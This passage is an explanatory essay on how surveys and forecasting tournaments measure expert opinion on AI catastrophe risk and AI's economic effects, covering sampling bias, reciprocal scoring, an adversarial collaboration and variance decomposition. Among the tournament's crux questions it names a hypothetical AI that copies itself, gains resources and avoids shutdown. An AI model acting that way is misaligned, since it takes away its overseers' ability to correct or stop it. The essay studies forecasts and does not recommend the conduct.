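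But a sample can match the field on employer, region and citations and still differ from it in opinion. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends the surveys she leads, concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. Her best evidence that they don't produce the headline figure is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have answered out of concern about AI risk, so heavy participation by committed campaigners can't explain the result.

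Non-response may still bias the survey's estimates slightly upward. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, so the estimates will be higher if interest makes people more likely to reply. Refusals by sceptics would also raise them. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinion might explain about 10% of non-response. If that 10% of non-respondents would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share of the field at or above 5% would be 53%, and the median would not change.

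Worried researchers are probably somewhat more likely to answer, but no one has found a bias large enough to bring the 5% median close to zero. A few very high estimates could still inflate the mean.

A lower estimate from a different team gives some reason for caution. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues report a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome in that survey, compared with 5% in their own surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2019 survey had a response rate of 20%, so low participation doesn't obviously explain the lower figure. The difference may come from who replied, the year, or people's habit of choosing round numbers.

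### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey in 2025 with about 50% more respondents than the 2023 survey. Its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, so any selection effect could be larger. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers who answered a question about the pace of AI preferred slower progress, while 39% preferred faster. Opinion may well have shifted, but the difference could also come from how the questions were worded. The 2023 question asked which rate of progress over five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's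 future, and someone could feel optimistic about the current pace and still support a temporary halt for safety reasons.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls of Americans from 2026, each with its own wording. The share saying that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. All five found a majority, so that conclusion doesn't depend on one pollster's phrasing. But because answers varied this much within a single year, a change from 60% in one poll to 70% in another would not be good evidence of a trend.

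Wording can also cause problems when organisers report the answers. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, which announced a repeated expert panel, made this argument about the panel's question on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 by experts, superforecasters and the public, who all answered the same questions. The questions used a benchmark from the organisation METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened in April, the best AI model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The median date for AI to manage eight-hour tasks was 2030 among experts, 2028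 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The choice of group therefore made little difference to the end-of-year forecast but changed the date for eight-hour tasks by up to nine years.

The experts' two answers also imply different rates of progress. They expected the length of task to grow 2.3-fold in about eight months, and then to take at least three more years to grow 2.4-fold. They may have expected progress to slow down, but the difference may also come from how the questions were put. The first asked what length tasks would reach by a given date, and the second asked when they would reach a given length. A change of that kind was enough to double the timeline in the 2023 survey.

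## Experts and superforecasters asked the same questions about AI catastrophe

The surveys of AI researchers compared people who all worked in the field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put the same questions to superforecasters and to domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of a subject. The two groups had four months to change each other's minds, but they mostly failed to do so on AI.

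### Recruitment and the four stages

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.

The superforecasters had built their records mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines. In one six-year forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

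To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk (human extinction or permanent collapse). They also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers chose those with the most expertise. The final 80 included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. Only the AI specialists count as domain experts on AI questions, so the expert medians for AI come from about 30 people.

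Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two kinds of team. In the fourth, each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and participants could revise their forecasts a last time. Forecasts remained individual throughout, so anyone could disagree with their team.

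### Reciprocal scoring

The institute paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for accuracy. It could score forecasts about 2024 or 2030 against what happened, but outcomes for dates like 2100 would come too late to pay participants. For those later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer their predictions were to the forecasts those groups actually gave.

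Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Ana's own answer is 20%, and she predicts a median of 3% for the superforecasters and 13% for the AI experts. Ben's answer is 1%, and he predicts medians of 2% and 6%. The real medians were 2.13% and 12%. If the score adds up the errors, Ana wins because she is off by 1.9 percentage points and Ben by 6.1, even though her forecast is much higher than either median.

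The method assumes that careful people working separately will tend to arrive near the truth, so anyone trying to predict their answers has a reason to study the question just as carefully. But if the others all share a mistake, a forecaster scores best by predicting that mistake.

In the tournament, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, though there were only five experts in the top fifth.

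Hadshar suggests that the lower forecasts would deserve more weight if reciprocal scores predict real accuracy, which nobody has established for long-range questions. The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores overall only because they were better at predicting one another, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know what their colleagues think.

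Another explanation is that people tend to overestimate how much others agree with them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts. Most participants gave low forecasts, so a worried participant who made that mistake would score badly whether or not the worry was justified.

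### The two groups' forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median probability that AI will cause each by a given year.

| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
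| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap for 2100 is large, but the groups differ proportionally much more about 2030, so they disagree about when AI will become dangerous as well as whether it will. A survey after the tournament, which asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, is consistent with this. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

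The groups disagree mostly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people, and less about whether such a catastrophe would go on to wipe out nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by 2100 by its median for catastrophe gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These figures only roughly estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe would wipe out nearly everyone, because medians don't combine exactly.

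Specialists also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for other extinction risks. The nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, compared with 0.074% for the superforecasters. That gap is much smaller than the AI gap in percentage points, but the ratios are similar, about sevenfold for nuclear weapons and eightfold for AI. The AI gap may therefore reflect a general difference between specialists and superforecasters more than anything specific to AI.

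Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. The choice of participants can therefore greatly affect a panel's probability without changing which risk the panel would give the most extra resources.

### Why discussion changed so little

According to Karger and colleagues, neither group materially influenced the other. Their AI forecasts came somewhat closer during the later stages, but the superforecasters became more sceptical over the same period, moving away from the experts. Group polarization could explain that shift, since the superforecasters already leaned towards low probabilities, but so could good arguments for low probabilities.

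Karger and colleagues argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would answer the same way. The desire to confirm existing views could also have kept the sceptics' forecasts low.

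Some causes were more mundane. Participants later complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss complicated disagreements, and that many people had lost interest by the time the experts and superforecasters met. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The remaining experts were often a minority in their teams, which may have put some pressure on them to lower their forecasts.

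### Objections to the expert sample

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Critics therefore argue that the tournament compared superforecasters with a social circle worried about AI rather than with people working in AI generally. The organisers accept that their experts were not a representative sample.

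The demands of the tournament may also have affected who took part. Superforecasters already spend evenings on forecasting, but doing it for four months is an odd choice for a busy scientist. The scientists who agree may be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity.

The survey by Grace and colleagues, which drew its sample from publication records, gives some idea of how much the network mattered. Its median for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years was 5%, while the tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction by 2100. The survey's figure should be higher because its question covered more outcomes, but the comparison gives no sign that recruiting through the network produced an unusually worried group. Leaders within that network are far more worried, with 59 people at a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential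 risk giving a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that the group was selected for high concern.

Other critics thought the experts knew too little. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before. Better-informed participants might have been more worried, so this problem could have biased the estimates in the opposite direction from the one about networks.

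*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that the experts, rather than the superforecasters, are probably wrong. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general may be more likely to become experts on them, and they seldom find out through their work that they were wrong. In the tournament, people who worried more about AI also worried more about other things. For one catastrophe that seems to have little to do with AI, the median probability was 0.14% among the third of participants most concerned about AI and 0.01% among the least concerned third. The experts may still know of dangers that outsiders miss, but they had months during the tournament to describe them.

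That last step is weaker than it looks because the discussion seems to have worked poorly. There is also evidence linking knowledge to worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Learning the concepts may make people worried, or being worried may lead people to learn them. Neither the survey nor a comparison of experts with outsiders can distinguish between these explanations.

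The organisers also gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, which may have biased their forecasts. Four of the estimates were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction was 3%, which looks like anchoring. One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, suspected that the 10% on the list had discouraged others from going higher, so the list may have lowered some forecasts.

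Everyone received the same list, so anchoring alone could explain the gap between the groups only if it affected experts much more than superforecasters. That is possible, since superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but nobody tested it. Nobody tested whether either group would have been as sensitive to the response format as the public, whose median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. Both tests would have required only showing a different page to a random half of the participants.

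### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Across all topics, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

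AI progressed much faster than either group had expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
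| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be 65 times higher on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI. But all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they count as a single surprise, the factor is closer to three, which is weak evidence. The right factor is probably between the two.

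The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected technology in general to advance faster. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the climate experts 0.60 million. The climate experts were not the same people who forecast AI, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

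Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both methods did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. A forecaster who had learned from experience to expect little change would have scored well on those questions and badly on AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters could have.

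The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks for 2100. The two may still be related, because only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and accuracy on carbon capture may be a poor guide to anyone's judgment of AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

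### Whose AI forecasts deserve more weight

People who trust the superforecasters point to their record and their practice in combining other people's views, including those of experts. Some add that extinction by AI would require humanity to lose a struggle against it, and that knowing how to build a language model gives no special insight into how governments and armies would respond.

Those who favour the experts reply that the forecasters' record comes from a different kind of question. A forecaster can check how often border disputes have led to war, but there are no past cases of machines more capable than people. Forecasters can also follow world politics in the news, whereas few people outside the field knew in 2022 how quickly AI was improving. And good forecasters don't all give low numbers. Hadshar lists a figure from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of 1.9% for extinction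 from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median.

In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied, superforecasters and virologists both overestimated how well novices would do with the help of AI, but the superforecasters guessed lower and so were closer. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both guessed too low on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off because they guessed lower. Superforecasters may be better at judging how far a new ability will change what people do in practice, and experts may be better at judging which abilities are coming. Two cases are not enough to establish that, but forecasting an AI catastrophe requires both kinds of judgment.

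Combining the two groups' forecasts into one number still requires choosing weights. Averaging their medians for extinction by 2100 equally gives 1.7%. Weighting them by the number of people who answered, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, gives 1.0%. The second figure is lower only because the people who were recruited and answered the question happened to include more superforecasters than AI experts.

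### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly and agree on what evidence would change its mind.

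The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers chose the 11 concerned participants because they expected each to give a probability above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and funded this project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

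The project lasted eight weeks. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each held a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. The organisers paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with outside AI experts. The effort to persuade was therefore aimed more at the sceptics than at the concerned group.

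The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
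| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to take the risk seriously. Those three would probably have lowered their forecasts even without the project. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

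The organisers had picked the sceptics for their scepticism, and the sceptics had already heard months of argument in the tournament without being persuaded. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one side argued that failing to persuade them is therefore much weaker evidence against the case for AI risk than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters would be. The other side replied that the tournament had included a broader group of superforecasters, who had not changed their forecasts much either. The reply has some merit, but the tournament's discussions were poor and the collaboration's participants were hand-picked, so nobody has yet tested how ordinary superforecasters respond to good discussion.

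Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the groups' summaries of each other's views mostly matched what the other side had written. But none of the sceptics' summaries included one concerned participant's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had argued the opposite, that many things must go wrong for everyone to die. Someone who starts from one of these assumptions can follow the other side's reasoning and still reach a very different probability.

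Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species extinct. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of interviews on a popular podcast, also concludes that people disagree about AI risk mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over moral values.

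Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, and the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. The survey reached only people who had finished a project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

### Cruxes that would change their minds

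The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers also considered questions that AI experts had proposed in a related project, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for about an hour's work each.

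The value of a crux depends on how likely an event is and how much it would change a person's forecast. One of the examples that Rosenberg and colleagues give is a person called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

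0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

By the same rule, a sceptic can be open-minded and still expect their forecast to change very little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will raise that forecast to 1%, because that possibility alone would put their current forecast above 0.1%.

The rule also determines what kind of question can settle a dispute. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect it to narrow the average gap between them, since neither expects their own forecast to change on average. They have to disagree about how likely the event is but agree on what the risk would be if it happened and if it didn't. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and close to zero if it didn't. The first person must then see about a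 1% chance of the explosion and the second about a 44% chance, and by 2030 they will agree almost completely about the risk.

The real participants also disagreed about what events would mean. The table gives the median answers to four of the questions. The alignment researchers in the second row work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
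|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

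The first question, about tests by METR or a similar group, was one of the best for bringing the sides together. Theory usually didn't persuade the sceptics, but a demonstration would, and this one would raise their median tenfold to 1%. The concerned group would still be far higher, at 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from about 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

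No single question did much better. For half the participants in each group, the best question was worth at least 5% to 10% as much as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Several often-debated questions were worth almost nothing, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 and whether governments would require companies to test their models. The organisers did not ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once, so the answers together might narrow the gap more.

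Two of the most informative events in the table are changes of mind by other people. The concerned group would revise its forecasts if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, and the sceptics would do so if superforecasters did. Each group may be deferring to people it trusts, or it may assume they would change their minds only if they had learned something important. In either case, the members of a group don't reach their numbers independently, so eleven forecasts from one community contain less information than eleven from strangers.

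Some of the answers were also unstable. One question concerned "escalating warning shots", two AI-caused disasters of which the second would be deadlier than the first. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median forecast of the risk was 37% if these disasters happened and much lower if they didn't. In the longer version, it was 17% if they happened and 23.4% if they didn't. The forecasts may have reversed because people had thought about how governments would react, or because the organisers had reworded the question.

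### Near agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

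At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, a halving of the population because of AI with the wrong goals, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that at least one of these would happen, and the concerned group gave 40%.

The time horizon and the list of outcomes changed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Another question helps separate them a little. It kept the 2100 deadline but asked only whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, and the medians were 1% and 32%. Dropping the requirement of extinction or near-permanent collapse therefore reduced the gap from a factor of more than 160 to 32, and the longer horizon and still wider list of outcomes removed nearly all the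 rest. Some of the final agreement may reflect shared ignorance, since someone with no idea what the next thousand years will bring could easily settle on 30% or 40%.

Even so, "sceptic" is misleading for many of these people. Several called their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

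## How much of the spread lies between experts: the 2026 study of AI and the economy

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration ended with medians more than 160 times apart. That gap shows how far the two groups disagree, but not how unsure each person is. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups about the American economy in 2030 and 2050, then calculated how much of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement between people and how much from each person's own uncertainty.

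### The invitation lists and the people who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI professionals (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Karger and colleagues documented a sampling frame, the list of people eligible for an invitation, for each expert group. The economists' frame included people who had written papers on AI or economic growth, speakers at conferences on AI and the economy, staff of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions, and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. The AI professionals came from think tanks and from companies with the largest models, the best leaderboard scores or the most funding. These lists let the organisers compare the people who answered with those who didn't.

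Of the 4,866 experts the organisers contacted, only 147 (3%) completed the survey, and 26 of those did not meet the criteria for their group. By contrast, 38 of the 54 superforecasters took part. Economists with more than 20 years' experience made up 57% of the sampling frame but only 26% of the respondents, and North Americans made up 55% and 35%. Only two of the 69 economists came from the well-known group.

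Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and continent by reweighting, which gives more influence to people from underrepresented groups. If experience were the only factor, each economist with more than 20 years of it would have a weight of 57/26, or about 2.2. Matching the continents as well disturbs the match on experience, so the procedure adjusts the weights for each factor in turn until both match. The largest final weight was 13 times the smallest and gave one economist about 6% of the total, compared with 1.4% under equal weighting.

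Reweighting left the economists' median growth forecast at 2.5% a year but had a much larger effect on their forecast of labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was about 62% at the time of the survey. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58% before reweighting and 55% after it, so reweighting increased the predicted fall from four percentage points to seven. Karger and colleagues say at one point that reweighting had minimal effects on the results, which is hard to reconcile with this change to a headline finding.

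The correction assumes that the senior North American economists who answered think like those who didn't, which is a strong assumption with a 3% response rate. The other expert groups were too small to reweight, so their results describe only the people who took part.

### Two forecasters and four sources of spread

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents also gave one range for economic growth overall and another for growth if progress is rapid.

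Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each range and merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one. They could then work out what each person must expect without rapid progress, because

overall mean = p × mean if rapid + (1 − p) × mean if not rapid

where *p* is that person's probability of rapid progress. Someone who expects 2.5% growth overall, sees a 10% chance of rapid progress and expects 4% growth in that case must expect about 2.3% otherwise.

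The rest of the method relies on one rule about variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When numbers fall into groups, their total variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' means. Karger and colleagues applied this rule to the scenarios and then to the forecasters. They illustrate it with two imaginary people forecasting growth in 2030:

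| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Mean growth if rapid (standard deviation) | Mean growth if not (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A gets 80% of the weight in the rapid scenario, and mean growth there is 7.6%. Without rapid progress, A gets 40% of the weight and mean growth is 2.24%. The two means differ by 5.36 percentage points, and the square of that difference is 28.7.

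| Source of spread | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) | 0.19 | 3% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 28.7 × average of (0.4 × 0.6) and (0.1 × 0.9) | 4.74 | 78% |
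| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 28.7 × 0.15² | 0.65 | 11% |

The 0.15 is the distance between each forecaster's probability and the average of 0.25.

The two kinds of disagreement together make up only 14% of the spread, although one forecaster thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. Most of the spread exists because neither of them knows whether progress will be rapid. Even when disagreement's share is this small, the choice of forecasters can still affect a panel's forecast substantially. This pair's mean growth forecast is 3.6%, while a pair who both thought like A would have a mean of 4.4%.

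### What the economists disagreed about

In the real forecasts, the choice of scenario mattered much less:

| Forecast | Uncertainty within each forecaster, given AI progress | Disagreement, given AI progress | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 5.2% |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Economists, labour force participation in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.7% |
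| AI professionals, labour force participation in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 4.3% |

The whole spread for growth in 2030 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. An economist's own uncertainty within a scenario would alone produce a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and disagreement among economists within a scenario would alone produce 0.6. Differences between scenarios account for 5.2% of the spread, made up of 4.9% from the economists' own uncertainty about the pace of AI and 0.3% from their disagreement about it.

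Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the disagreement was about the AI, not the economics.

The method slightly favours their conclusion because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to disagree about economics. The effect is probably small for growth in 2030, since the economists' medians for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people can imagine different AI abilities for the same scenario.

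The 0.3% also depends on who answered. A and B thought rapid progress would add roughly four to six points to growth, so their disagreement about its probability mattered a good deal. By contrast, the median economist expected 3.3% growth by 2030 with rapid progress and 2.5% overall. If more of the panel believed in explosive growth, a much larger share of the spread could lie between scenarios, even with the same disagreement about the pace of AI.

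In the table on labour force participation, disagreement between AI professionals accounted for more of the spread in the 2050 forecasts than individual uncertainty did, so two small panels of these professionals could easily report quite different medians.

None of these shares measures bias that everyone has in common. If every forecast of growth were two points too low, adding two points to all of them would correct the error without changing any of the shares. One possible source of shared bias is the graph of past values displayed prominently on the survey screen. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored too strongly on it. If they did, the graph would also have made the groups look more alike.

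### Close medians, and a survey where professions split

The groups gave almost the same forecasts for growth in 2030, and moved apart when they had to imagine a more unusual future:

| Median forecast | Economists | AI professionals | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
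| Annual growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Any mixture of these groups would forecast growth of about 2.5% for the late 2020s. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the choice between economists and AI professionals matters, because an economy growing by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years and one growing by 5.3% doubles in about 13. Even in that scenario, the AI professionals differed more among themselves than from the economists, since the middle half of their answers ran from 3.1% to 10%.

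The economist William Nordhaus got a very different result in 1994, when he asked 19 people how much global warming would cost the world economy. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. The survey included so few natural scientists that the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap that large would dominate any combined estimate.

Suppose ten economists expect an average loss of 1% of income and five natural scientists expect 25%, and each person's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of three percentage points. The panel's mean is 9%, and the gap between the professions accounts for 93% of the total variance. If the panel instead had five economists and ten natural scientists, the mean would be 17%.

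One likely reason for the contrast is that people in every profession can look up a long published record of growth and official forecasts of it. The damage from several degrees of warming has no comparable record. AI catastrophe is more like climate damage in lacking such a record, and in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The close agreement on economic growth is therefore weak evidence that professions would agree about AI disasters.

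### Asking the same people again

A single survey also can't show whether opinion is changing. If next year's respondents give higher numbers, the reason may be that they are different people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, that answers new questions every month for three years. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

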